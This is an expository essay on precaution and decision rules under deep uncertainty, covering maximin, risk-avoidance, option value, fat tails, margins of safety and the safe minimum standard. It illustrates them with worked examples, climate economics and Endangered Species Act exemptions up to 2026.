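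In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that risk-avoidance also picks out the ethical facts that should matter to people who favour the precautionary principle. The deploy/hold table suggests why. Suppose research narrows the probability of catastrophe from somewhere between 1% and 10% to exactly 5.5%. A government that follows maxmin expected utility switches from holding to deploying. But measuring the probability precisely does not make the people exposed to the risk any safer. A government that is risk-avoidant in Buchak's sense values deploying at about −18 and still holds.

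This is a good argument against making ignorance the whole reason for precaution, but risk-avoidance can't replace the other models entirely. If the chance is only known to lie between 1% and 10%, the risk-avoidant government values deploying at anything from 78 down to −109, and it still needs a way to choose within that range. The two attitudes are compatible, and in Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* each gives a reason to divide a donation between several charities. Risk-avoidance also faces the problem of consistency over time, because Buchak's theory, too, gives up one of Savage's axioms. She has defended resolute choice as an answer to arguments about exploitation.

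### Precaution without comparable values

Some defenders of precaution say that values can be as indeterminate as probabilities. There may be no fact about how the loss of a species compares with a gain in income, in which case neither is better and they aren't equally good. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precise versions of the precautionary principle contradict other plausible rules of choice. Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that Peterson assumed that all outcomes can be compared, which excludes the cases where people most want the principle.

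Stewart's two theorems drop that assumption. They require only that a person can say which options on any list are acceptable. Two options can both be acceptable without being equally good, and the person doesn't have to be able to compare the likelihood of every pair of events.

The first theorem concerns a principle that prohibits the option more likely to lead to catastrophe, and permits both options if catastrophe is equally likely. Suppose two policies each carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. The first has a 9% chance of causing a famine and a 1% chance of causing human extinction, while the second has a 1% chance of causing a famine and a 9% chance of causing human extinction. The principle permits both. But it is also plausible that shifting probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves a policy, and by that standard only the first policy is acceptable. This contradiction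 is easy to avoid. Stewart admits that a defender of precaution might drop the clause that permits both options when catastrophe is equally likely, and there is little reason to keep it.

The second theorem uses a weaker principle, which applies when two options each have one catastrophic outcome, neither catastrophe is preferable to the other, and neither is negligibly unlikely. It prohibits the option that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. Stewart shows that this contradicts the very modest claim that the more dangerous option is acceptable in at least one such pair with the same possible outcomes. For example, one medical technology might have a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 9% chance of ending a terrible disease, while another has a 3% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of ending it. If a difference of two percentage points counts as "sufficiently more likely", anyone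 who thinks the second technology is acceptable has to reject the principle.

The proof takes only a few lines because the two claims are almost direct opposites. It is useful because it shows that appealing to incomparable values does not remove the conflict. But Gardiner's principle seems to avoid it. The principle doesn't apply to the two technologies, because people care a great deal about ending the disease, which violates his second condition. Maximin doesn't prohibit the second technology either, since both have the same worst outcome. The theorem works best against principles that prohibit the more dangerous option no matter how much people would gain from it.

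Stewart also suggests a way to combine precaution with trade-offs. A government would first keep only the options that have the highest expected utility under at least one admissible probability. It would then apply maxmin expected utility to those options. With a range of 1% to 10%, deploying is best at the lower end and holding is best at the upper end, so the government keeps both in the first step and chooses holding in the second.

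But the order of the steps can eliminate a sensible compromise. Suppose someone can bet $100 on red or on black from an urn whose composition is completely unknown, or take a sure $40. Whatever the urn contains, one of the bets is worth at least $50 on average, so the sure $40 is never the best option and the person has to discard it. They must then choose between two bets, either of which might have no chance of winning. Maxmin expected utility alone would recommend the $40, as would many people who favour precaution. Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, so that a government avoids catastrophe first and maximises expected utility afterwards. That protects the cautious option, but it also requires the government to give up any benefit, however large, for a slightly smaller chance of catastrophe.

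## Deciding how much protection to buy

Deploying or holding is a yes-or-no choice, but most precautions come in amounts. A government can build a sea wall four metres high or seven, and hold back a technology for one year or fifty. Sunstein, who led the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, has been writing for about 20 years about how much protection to buy. He has always opposed a general precautionary principle while making an exception for catastrophes, but the terms of that exception have changed.

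### What Sunstein kept of the precautionary principle

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein rejected the precautionary principle for much the same reason as Manson: precautions carry risks too. He thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Someone who worries about a new drug, for example, may overlook the patients who would die without it. People fear what recent news has made vivid, dislike losing what they have more than missing a gain, and trust nature more than technology.

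He kept an anti-catastrophe principle and the margin of safety. Under the principle, regulators who face a potentially catastrophic risk and can't assign it a probability may give priority to eliminating the worst case, as long as they consider the cost. A margin of safety is protection beyond what the best estimate of the danger would call for. An engineer who expects a bridge to carry 100 tonnes adds a margin of safety by building it to carry 200, even though the collapse of one bridge wouldn't be a national catastrophe.

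A year later, in "Irreversible and Catastrophic", he separated two reasons for extra precaution that treaties and statutes often treat as one. Losing a rare beetle species is irreversible but not catastrophic. An earthquake that flattens a city is catastrophic, even if people can rebuild the city in twenty years. He thought that irreversible harm justifies paying for the chance to act later, and that catastrophic harm justifies special attention to the worst case.

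### Paying to keep an option open

All losses are irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) gives the example of somebody who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. He thinks environmentalists who stress irreversibility mean something more specific. Sometimes they mean that the thing lost differs in kind from anything that could replace it, as when a species dies out. This affects how people should think about the loss, but Sunstein says it doesn't suggest any particular policy. At other times they mean that a choice destroys flexibility, which economists can put a price on.

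Investors often pay to keep an option open. Someone might buy land with gold under it even though the gold would cost more to mine than it is worth, because the owner can start mining if costs fall. A regulator can likewise pay for a precaution now so that it can prevent a harm later if the harm turns out to be serious. It should pay no more than the option value, which is what the ability to act later is worth.

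Suppose a mine would earn a country $100 million and permanently destroy a valley. There is an 80% chance that the valley is ordinary and worth $20 million untouched, and a 20% chance that it contains something worth $300 million, such as a plant that yields a medicine. Preserving the valley forever is worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 300 = $76 million on average, so if the country had to decide for good today, it would dig. But suppose a survey will show within two years which kind of valley it is. If the country waits, it can dig if the valley is ordinary and preserve it otherwise, for an average of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 300 = $140 million. Waiting is worth $40 million more than digging now, so the country should delay the mine if the delay costs less than that.

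The $40 million comes entirely from what the country expects to learn, not from fear of the worst case. If the country could learn nothing from the survey, the option would be worthless. The country also doesn't need to know that *p*, the chance that the valley is valuable, is exactly 20%. Waiting gains 200 × *p* million dollars compared with digging now, so a delay that costs $10 million is worthwhile if *p* is above 5%.

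Option value can support either side of an argument about regulation. Some people have wanted to wait for better evidence before spending much on emission cuts, and they could argue that money sunk into a new energy system is hard to recover. Sunstein answers that some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, so a nation that waits may lose the chance to respond. He sums up the case for precaution as "act, then learn". Power plants last for decades, so emissions are harder to reverse than energy investments, but a full comparison would have to count both. Waiting for information can also be deadly, and Sunstein's 2024 essay gives the coronavirus pandemic as an example. He adds that a regulator who lacks the information to act usually also lacks the information to calculate how much harm delay would do.

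### Three prices for one danger

Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm has several versions, some stronger than others, and the differences are easiest to see in money. Suppose a country with total wealth of $1.25 trillion faces a 1% chance of a disaster that would destroy $1 trillion of it. How much should the country pay to remove the danger completely?

In its mildest form, the principle only requires regulators to take the expected value of a catastrophe seriously. A country facing a 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss has an expected loss of $10 billion, so it should pay up to that amount to eliminate the risk. Even this mild requirement matters, because people often neglect remote disasters, and politicians who prevent one bear the expense now while their successors enjoy the benefits.

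A stronger form adds a premium, as householders do when they pay more for insurance than their average loss. The reason is that losing most of what one has does more harm than a hundred losses of a hundredth of the size. A common way to model this is to assume that each halving of wealth hurts equally, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. The country should then pay up to *x* billion dollars, where

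1,250 − *x* = 1,250^0.99 × 250^0.01,

and *x* comes to about 20, twice the expected loss. If the disaster would destroy only $125 billion, the same method adds only about 5% to the expected loss. So the premium can be large for catastrophes and close to zero for everyday risks, without a separate rule for each.

The strongest form is maximin, which is meant for cases where the 1% probability estimate is unavailable. Under maximin, the country would pay any price below $1 trillion for protection, because it would then be certain to have more than the $250 billion it could otherwise be left with.

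| Version of the principle | Most the country pays to remove the danger | Most it pays to halve the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected value with a premium | about $20 billion | about $10 billion |
| Maximin | just under $1 trillion | nothing |

The last column shows that maximin doesn't always justify the most spending of the three. If the disaster can still happen, the worst outcome is the disaster plus the cost of the precaution, so under maximin the country refuses to pay even a dollar to halve its probability. Most real safety measures, such as inspections and better testing, lower the chance of a disaster without ruling it out. Maximin supports only measures that eliminate the worst case or make it less bad. Shelters and food reserves may qualify, and Sunstein counts such resilience as a precaution.

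Maximin would have the country pay an absurd amount to remove the danger, which is why Sunstein tells regulators to consider cost. But he gives no formula. Maxmin expected utility would give a figure. If the admissible probabilities of disaster range from 0.1% to 5%, and we treat dollars as utility, the country would pay up to $50 billion.

All of these prices also depend on the assumption that there is only one danger. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many terrible but lesser hazards whose probabilities it knows. If it follows maximin, it may spend so much on the first catastrophe that it has nothing left for a terrible hazard with a 90% chance of happening. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis has a milder version of this problem. Martin and Pindyck (2015) found that a society facing several catastrophes should not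 necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one would be worth the cost on its own. One reason is that each precaution leaves people poorer, so the next one forces them to give up something they need more.

### Four conditions for maximin in regulation

By 2019 Sunstein had turned to maximin itself. Sunstein (2019), in a draft of *Maximin*, called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulatory policy, because it would probably reduce well-being. In the published version, *Maximin* (2020), he softened this to "not a good idea" and added pandemics to the cases where regulators might want to use it. Both versions list four conditions under which the rule becomes attractive:

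1. The worst case is very bad and fairly likely.
2. The worst case is very unlikely, but so bad that its expected cost is still large.
3. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.
4. The probability distribution has a "fat tail", so that extreme outcomes are likelier than usual.

The first two conditions involve ordinary expected-value reasoning. A 20% chance of losing $1 trillion has an expected cost of $200 billion, and a one-in-10,000 chance of the same loss has an expected cost of $100 million. If a regulator can remove the first danger for $50 billion or the second for $50 million, both cost-benefit analysis and maximin support doing so. If removing the first danger costs $300 billion, only maximin still supports it. Sunstein endorses removing the worst case under these conditions only where conventional analysis might support it, so neither condition gives a regulator a reason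 to use maximin as a rule.

### Fat tails

The draft and the published article define a fat tail differently. In the draft, very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. In the article, they are more probable than is usual. The second definition is closer to the standard one, because even in a fat-tailed distribution larger disasters are generally rarer than smaller ones. They just don't become rare very quickly. Here are two invented distributions of losses that agree about the chance of losing more than $100 billion:

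| Chance of losing more than | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $200 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| $400 billion | 0.001% | 0.25% |
| $800 billion | one in a billion | 0.125% |

With the thin tail, the chance of exceeding a given loss falls tenfold for each extra $100 billion. An analyst who ignores every loss above $300 billion misses only about 2% of the expected cost of losses above $100 billion. With the fat tail, the chance only halves each time the loss doubles. Losses between $100 billion and $200 billion have a probability of 0.5%, so they add at least $0.5 billion to the expected cost. Losses between $200 billion and $400 billion are half as likely, but the minimum loss is twice as large, so they also add at least $0.5 billion, as does every later doubling. The expected cost is therefore infinite unless losses have an upper limit, in which case it depends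 on that limit.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that climate change has this structure. Nobody has observed a planet several degrees warmer than this one under modern conditions, and scientists can learn a great deal from data and still know little about events far outside its range. Weitzman showed mathematically that this remaining uncertainty fattens the tail, even for someone who updates their beliefs perfectly.

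His climate figures show how this can happen. Without feedbacks, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. Feedbacks raise this to 1.2/(1 − *g*), where *g* measures their strength. Weitzman used an estimate that gases escaping from warming soils would add 0.067 to *g*. If the warming would otherwise have been 3°C, this addition raises it to 3.6°C. If the warming would otherwise have been 10°C, *g* is already 0.88, and the same small addition raises the warming to 22.6°C.

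Weitzman averaged 22 studies, added this feedback, and assumed a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called the figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". They look high today, since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming, though that range leaves out some of the slow feedbacks he wanted to include.

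His more famous result, the dismal theorem, is that a fat tail can make the expected value of saving one more dollar for the future infinite in a cost-benefit analysis. An extra dollar helps people more the poorer they are, and in the utility functions economists commonly use, the benefit grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A thin tail makes near-total ruin improbable enough to keep the average benefit finite, but a fat tail does not, so people today should apparently give up almost everything. Weitzman avoided this conclusion by limiting the weight given to the end of civilisation, much as economists use a finite value for a statistical life. The recommended policy then depends heavily on that limit, which he presumed to be very large and which nobody knows how to measure.

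William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built some of the best-known climate models, wrote the main reply, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He grants that the choice of distribution matters, but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. Fat tails alone don't make the expected loss infinite. Nordhaus explains elsewhere that the possible loss must also be unlimited, so the expected loss is finite if there is a limit on how bad things can get.

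Nordhaus also argued that the theorem leads to implausible conclusions. According to *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, he calculated that the world would have to be willing to pay $10 trillion to avoid a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. That would put the cost of the strike at $10²⁴, or very roughly ten billion years of the world's current output.

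The reply works against the infinite version. If every policy carries some chance of total ruin with a fat tail, every policy has an infinite expected loss, so expected loss can't be used to rank them. But Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities, and the basic idea still holds. An analyst who assumes a thin tail, or who stops the simulation at moderate damages, may leave out most of the danger. That justifies spending more than conventional models recommend, perhaps much more, but it doesn't justify maximin, because the analyst still multiplies losses by probabilities and still cares about halving the chance of disaster.

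### When safety costs a miracle

So maximin has a distinct role only under deep uncertainty, the main subject of Sunstein's 2024 essay. He first argues that some decisions don't require probabilities. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie anywhere from $150 million to $5 billion, the government should adopt it. Analysts call this breakeven analysis. Similarly, if certain uses of AI would do $500 million of damage and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban would be a mistake. The method fails when the ranges overlap, for instance when the costs run from zero to human extinction and the benefits from zero to $2 trillion.

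For those cases, Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what a government gives up by avoiding it. Both considerations weigh against banning the technology in his example, which could lose $10 million a year at worst and gain $2 billion at best. Where the downsides are about equal and one option has a far better upside, he even favours maximax, choosing the option with the best possible outcome.

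Gardiner's principle applies only if people care little about the gains they give up to remove the worst case. Sunstein thinks that real disputes nearly always fail this condition. Gardiner thinks climate change can meet it, because the economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein finds this implausible, since following maximin there would mean far higher energy prices and probably more poverty and unemployment. He concludes that anyone who wants to use maximin in costly cases has to defend it without Gardiner's condition.

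Gardiner and Sunstein are partly talking about different amounts of protection. Gardiner has in mind the cost of stabilising emissions, and Sunstein the cost of doing everything possible to eliminate the worst case. But they also disagree about what to do when the gains are large, because Sunstein still wants a rough comparison of the losses on each side. His approach covers more cases, but it requires people to judge how much worse one outcome is than another, and reasonable regulators could disagree about that.

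The possibility of large gains is the main reason he hesitates to apply maximin to new technology. In *Maximin* he warned that a technology may offer "miracles", extraordinarily high payoffs with a low or unknown probability, which may mirror the worst cases. Rowell (2020), in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, similarly compares catastrophes, which make people poorer and sicker, with "wonders", which make them wealthier and healthier. Someone who gives weight to a catastrophe with no known probability needs a reason to give none to an equally uncertain cure for cancer. One reason might be that people already live without the cure but couldn't recover from extinction.

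AI could turn out extremely badly or extremely well. Sunstein doubts that anyone has grounds for saying whether the chance that it will do horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. He also expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean giving up "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Yet he includes AI among the dangers for which strong protective measures are reasonable, if the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He writes that people will sleep better, and he accepts that they may take too many precautions.

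This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Someone can be unconcerned about excessive precautions only if we lose little by taking them, and he has just said that in the case of AI we could lose a great deal. He doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and he describes his concluding paragraphs as a possible request for help from decision theorists. He says that no simple rule works in the hardest cases and that nothing in decision theory can supply the judgement they require.

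### Setting the margin

Between ordinary cost-benefit analysis and removing the worst case at any price, a government can buy a margin of safety and adjust it. Suppose a coastal town is choosing the height of a sea wall, and a flood over the wall would do $1,000 million of damage. Engineers have a best estimate of the chance of such a flood over the wall's lifetime, and a more cautious estimate that they consider credible. The last two columns add the cost of the wall to the expected damage, in millions of dollars:

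| Height | Cost of wall | Chance of flood: best / cautious | Total on best estimate | Total on cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 40 | 10% / 25% | 140 | 290 |
| 5 m | 60 | 2% / 12% | 80 | 180 |
| 6 m | 90 | 0.5% / 5% | 95 | 140 |
| 7 m | 130 | 0.1% / 3% | 131 | 160 |

On the best estimate, the town should build to five metres. A sixth metre is a margin of safety that costs the town $15 million if the best estimate is right and saves it $40 million if the cautious estimate is right. A seventh metre loses money on both estimates, so it is not worth building unless a flood would do far more damage than the engineers think.

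The town should also look for alternatives before it pays for the extra metre. If a warning system costs $10 million and would halve the damage, a five-metre wall with the system comes to $80 million on the best estimate and $130 million on the cautious one. Both totals are lower than those for the six-metre wall. The town could also spend a little more on foundations that can carry a sixth metre, and add it if the sea rises faster than expected. Option value applies here too, since keeping the option to build higher is often cheaper than building the whole margin at once.

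Precautions can create new risks, too. A high wall may make people feel safe enough to build houses behind it. If a six-metre wall attracted enough housing to double the damage from a flood, its total on the cautious estimate would rise to $190 million, and the five-metre wall would be better. Sunstein gives the example of a pandemic, in which a government that wanted to remove every worst case might order people to stay at home "today, tomorrow and the day after". The order would do more harm the longer it lasted.

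A margin is probably too large if the next unit of protection would not be worth its cost even on the most pessimistic credible estimate, or if it takes money from protection against better-understood dangers. It may also be too large if nobody can name evidence that would justify reducing it. A margin is probably too small if near misses happen more often than the best estimate implies, or if scientists keep revising that estimate upwards. If the margin can't be widened later, that is a reason to start with a larger one.

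Under deep uncertainty, the town may have no cautious estimate to put in the table, but it can still calculate how much the sixth metre would have to lower the chance of a flood to be worth buying. The metre costs $30 million and protects against $1,000 million of damage, so the reduction must be more than three percentage points. Engineers who refuse to give a probability may still be willing to say whether a reduction that large is plausible.

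## Setting a safe minimum standard with a cost limit

A town can work out what a sixth metre of sea wall would have to achieve because it knows roughly what a flood would cost, but a wildlife agency rarely knows what the extinction of a species would cost. In 1952 the Berkeley economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a rule for such cases in his book *Resource Conservation*, more than fifty years before Gardiner published his core precautionary principle. His rule, the safe minimum standard, is to keep a resource above the level at which its loss becomes irreversible. Most economists now know it in the form Richard Bishop gave it in the 1970s, which makes an exception when the cost is unacceptably high.

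### The critical zone

Ciriacy-Wantrup had in mind renewable resources that people can run down too far, such as species, farmland and groundwater basins. A fish stock recovers from moderate fishing but may stop recovering if it shrinks enough. He called the range in which this happens the critical zone.

Seidl and Tisdell (2000), in *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*, stress that Ciriacy-Wantrup defined the critical zone by economics as well as biology. He considered a decline irreversible once reversing it would cost too much, which depends on technology, what people want and their institutions. This can happen well before the biological point of no return. For example, protecting a herd of 2,000 antelope may take only a hunting ban, while rebuilding it from 50 animals may take decades of captive breeding that nobody will pay for.

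Since nobody knows exactly where the zone begins, the standard has to lie safely above it. Ciriacy-Wantrup thought a single target number was usually impractical and preferred to describe the standard as a set of practices or conditions. For rivers, he suggested keeping enough oxygen in the water for fish to live, which meant officials didn't have to put a price on clean water.

Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, used the California condor as his example. About 50 birds were left, and he thought the species might already be in the critical zone. Biologists captured the last wild condors in 1987 to breed them, and there are now more than 500. The decline was reversible, but reversing it took decades of expensive work.

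### Conservation as insurance

Ciriacy-Wantrup compared the cost of staying above the critical zone to an insurance premium, because people would pay a small, fairly predictable amount to avoid a loss that might be enormous. He expected the premium to be small if the threat came from human activity and people acted before the situation was desperate. For example, saving a species requires only a remnant population, which a change in farming practices may be enough to protect.

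Bishop's examples show why the possible loss is hard to measure. Some American states once paid bounties for killing horseshoe crabs, which researchers later found useful for detecting bacterial toxins. When he wrote, scientists had tested only about 2% of flowering plants for alkaloids, the group of compounds that includes morphine and quinine. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, call this state of knowledge "nescience", meaning that people can't list all the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities.

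Some economists doubt that the losses would be large. As Bishop and Scott report, R. David Simpson and Amy Craft estimated in 1996 that one more species was worth about $33,000 to drug research. Losing a quarter of all species would cost $111 billion, or about 0.01% of projected world output. There are so many species that researchers can usually find a substitute for a lost one. Bishop and Scott reply that the estimate leaves out farming, energy and the ecosystems that support life. It also assumes that drugs are easy to substitute for one another, and Simpson and Craft later found that their result depends on the model.

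The reply leaves open the possibility of large losses, but it works better for extinctions in general than for any particular species. The loss of one obscure beetle species is hard to present as a credible catastrophe, so the case for preserving it has to rest on the cost being low.

### Bishop's game against nature

Ciriacy-Wantrup wrote that his standard was related to minimax solutions in game theory, and Bishop's *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978) developed the connection. In a game against nature, the government chooses a policy and "nature" determines the state of the world, with unknown probabilities. The game's table lists losses instead of payoffs, so the government applies the maximin rule by choosing the policy whose largest loss is smallest.

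Suppose that preserving a plant costs $30 million in lost development. A new disease may or may not strike, and the plant is certain to provide the only cure. Without the cure, the disease would do $300 million of damage. These figures are invented, and the table shows losses in millions of dollars:

| | No disease | The disease strikes | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | 30 | 30 | 30 |
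| Develop | 0 | 300 | 300 |

Under maximin the government preserves the plant, since it can then lose at most $30 million.

Bishop saw two problems with using this as a rule. If preservation cost $299,999,999, the government would still have to pay it to avoid a possible loss that was one dollar larger. And nobody knows the $300 million figure, because people can't foresee what a species will be good for. He therefore proposed that society avoid extinction unless the social cost of doing so is "unacceptably large". A low cost makes both problems less serious, because the choice looks less extreme and officials can be more confident that the unknown loss exceeds the cost.

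Bishop estimated that preserving the condor meant giving up about $3 million a year, mostly from oil under the main nesting area. Subtracting the measurable benefits of preservation, such as recreation, gives the net cost. If those benefits were worth $2 million a year, the net cost would be $1 million, and the public would have to decide whether that was too much. Bishop noted that even $3 million was perhaps 1% of what Americans spent on chewing gum.

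The economists John Krutilla and Anthony Fisher reached nearly the same rule from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They would favor preservation unless development's measured advantage was probably larger than preservation's unmeasured benefits, including option value. But their analyst has to judge how large those unmeasured benefits might be, while Bishop's analyst only reports the cost and leaves the decision to the public.

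The chewing gum comparison makes almost any cost look small when species are considered one at a time. At the time, the federal government listed 188 kinds of mammals, birds and reptiles as threatened, and protecting them all at $3 million each would have cost $564 million a year. Bishop answered that the condor was unusually expensive because it nested near oil. That is a fair answer about the condor, but a government still needs a limit on total spending, for the same reason that it needs one on spending to reduce many small risks.

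### When the same rule favours extinction

In 1991 Bishop helped to undermine his own argument. Ready and Bishop, in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, showed that two equally plausible games lead to opposite choices. The table above is an example of what they called the insurance game, where the unknown is whether the disease will strike. In the lottery game, the disease is already here, and the unknown is whether the plant will yield a cure. With the same costs, the losses are:

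| | The plant has no cure | The plant has a cure | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | 330 | 30 | 330 |
| Develop | 300 | 300 | 300 |

If the government preserves the plant and finds no cure, society suffers the disease and has also paid for preservation. If the government develops instead, the worst case is only the disease. Under maximin, the government therefore lets the plant die out, even if preserving it would cost only a dollar.

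A real decision often involves uncertainty about both the disease and the plant, and maximin still rejects preservation when the two tables are combined. The worst case of preserving is that the disease strikes and the plant is useless, for a loss of $330 million, while the worst case of developing is still a loss of $300 million. Maximin favours preservation in the first table only because the plant is certain to work.

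Ready and Bishop concluded that game theory can't justify the safe minimum standard, although they found it intuitively appealing. Their result also shows that maximin doesn't fit well with much of what people call precaution, because protection that might fail doesn't improve the worst case. Under maximin, the authorities left Hansson's dying lake untreated for the same reason.

As with the lake, Gardiner could say that the lottery game doesn't meet his second condition, so his principle doesn't apply. He would then avoid recommending extinction, but he would have no argument for preserving the plant.

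Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations*, argues that game theory can justify the standard after all. As Seidl and Tisdell explain, he replaces maximin with minimax regret, which favors preserving the plant in both games. The largest regret from preserving is 30 in both tables, which occurs if the disease never comes in the first and if the plant is useless in the second. The largest regret from developing is 270 in both, which occurs if the disease comes in the first and if the plant would have provided a cure in the second.

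In these tables, minimax regret sets a cost limit of $150 million, half the possible loss, and favours preservation below it. It also avoids the absurd result in Bishop's case, because paying $299,999,999 to preserve could bring a regret of that amount, while developing could bring a regret of only one dollar.

Seidl and Tisdell are not persuaded, because somebody still has to choose the game and the rule, and to estimate a loss that nobody can foresee. The limit of half the loss also stays the same however unlikely the cure is. Suppose each of ten plants might hold the cure, and each costs $100 million to preserve. A government applying minimax regret to each plant separately would preserve all ten, spending $1 billion to avoid a loss of $300 million. Palmini's rule handles the reversal better than maximin does, but a government using it would still need to decide how much to spend.

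### Who decides that the cost is too high

Bishop called the limit a social decision about how much people living now will give up for people living later, and he never claimed that economists could set it. In the 1978 article, he described the point at which costs become excessive as a matter of intergenerational distribution.

The economist Ulrich Hampicke, whom Seidl and Tisdell discuss, asks for whom the cost is unacceptable. A forest reserve may be cheap for a country but ruinous for the farmers who lose their land. He thinks a fairer distribution of wealth would remove this conflict in many poor countries, where the sacrifice seems too large mainly because it falls on people who can least afford it. The limit therefore depends partly on compensation. Before a government calls a cost unacceptable, it should say whether the cost would still be unacceptable if richer people paid it.

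Some writers want the affected communities to set the standard by discussion. Seidl and Tisdell see promise in this but doubt that local control always improves conservation. People disagree about the facts and about how much uncertainty to bear, and some of those who lose, most obviously future generations, can never take part in the discussion.

Alan Randall and Michael Farmer base the standard on ethics instead of game theory. Bishop and Scott report that Randall and Farmer argued in 1995 that three major schools of ethics all support considering limits that protect later generations. Randall and Farmer object to treating the exchange of 90 cents' worth of biodiversity for a dollar's worth of ground beef as a routine gain. They would let society cross the limit only after an "extraordinary decision process", a serious and searching inquiry. Basing the standard on ethics avoids Ready and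 Bishop's reversal, because extinction takes the species away from later generations whether the uncertainty is about the disease or the cure.

Bishop and Scott add an argument from American trust law. Courts expect trustees to be more careful with other people's property than businesspeople would be with their own, and to put the safety of the assets before growth. If people living today hold the earth's resources in trust, they should be similarly cautious. Buchak has a similar view about choosing for people whose attitudes to risk nobody knows.

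Many economists would reply that later generations will probably be richer, so poorer people today shouldn't make sacrifices for them. Discounting also weakens the case for sacrifice, because at 3% a year, a dollar lost a century from now counts for about five cents today. Bishop and Scott answer that output figures overstate past progress by ignoring environmental damage, and that nobody knows how long growth will last.

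The trust analogy also doesn't show that every species must be preserved, because a trustee with a duty to preserve the whole inheritance may still sell one asset to buy a better one. The argument is strongest where nobody can tell what would be a fair replacement, which is the situation Ciriacy-Wantrup described. Even then, it supports a strong presumption against extinction but doesn't establish what cost should overcome it. Duty seems a better foundation for the standard than maximin, but some procedure still has to set the cost limit.

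### Exemptions under the Endangered Species Act

The United States has had such a procedure since 1978. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 originally gave federal agencies no way to go ahead with a project that was likely to wipe out a species. Mondaq's *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption* (2026) recounts how the Supreme Court enforced this in *TVA v. Hill* in 1978. The court stopped the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which was more than 80% complete, because it threatened a small fish called the snail darter. It read the act as requiring the government to prevent extinction "whatever the cost".

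Less than five months later, Congress created the Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the God Squad, which can exempt a project even if a species may die out as a result. Its members are senior federal officials and representatives of the affected states, and an exemption normally needs at least five votes. Mondaq's *Interior Secretary Convenes Endangered Species Committee (Aka "God Squad")* (2026) lists what the committee must find:

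- There is no reasonable and prudent alternative to the project.
- The project's benefits clearly outweigh those of alternatives that would conserve the species, and the project is in the public interest.
- The project matters regionally or nationally.
- The agency and the applicant have not already made an irreversible commitment of resources.

The last test stops an agency from building most of a dam and then arguing that it would be too expensive to stop.

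These tests resemble Bishop's rule, because preservation is the default and only a large cost can override it. They also resemble Randall and Farmer's extraordinary process, since the committee must normally hold a hearing, assemble a record and require measures to limit the harm.

The committee considered Tellico in January 1979 and unanimously refused an exemption. It found that the dam was a poor investment even counting only the cost of finishing it. On the same day it exempted the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, on condition that the developers protected whooping crane habitat downstream. Congress then overruled the Tellico decision in a spending bill, and the dam opened later that year. In 1979 nobody could have counted on the snail darter surviving, but it did because biologists had moved some of the fish and later found others elsewhere. The government took it off the endangered list in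 2022.

The second exemption came in 1992, when the committee allowed 13 of 44 disputed timber sales in the Oregon habitat of the northern spotted owl. The government withdrew the exemption the following year, after environmental groups challenged it in court.

The committee did not meet again until March 31, 2026, when it unanimously exempted oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. Greene (2026) counts this as the third exemption in the committee's history. It was the first under a separate clause that requires the committee to grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. Brown (2026) reports in *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said environmental lawsuits threatened the country's energy supply while it was at war with Iran. A federal court had found that it lacked jurisdiction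 to stop the meeting, and environmental groups sued again over the exemption.

The Gulf decision involved little scrutiny. The Lens' *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico* reports that the meeting lasted about 15 minutes. The exemption covers a whole federal drilling programme instead of one project, and the administration has said that Gulf oil and gas production is likely to jeopardise the survival of the Rice's whale. An energy shortage in wartime could be an unacceptably large cost, but the security clause didn't require the committee to ask how likely the shortage was, or whether the country could prevent it while still protecting the whales. Hansson's demand for symmetry would require at least as much evidence for the shortage as for the extinction.

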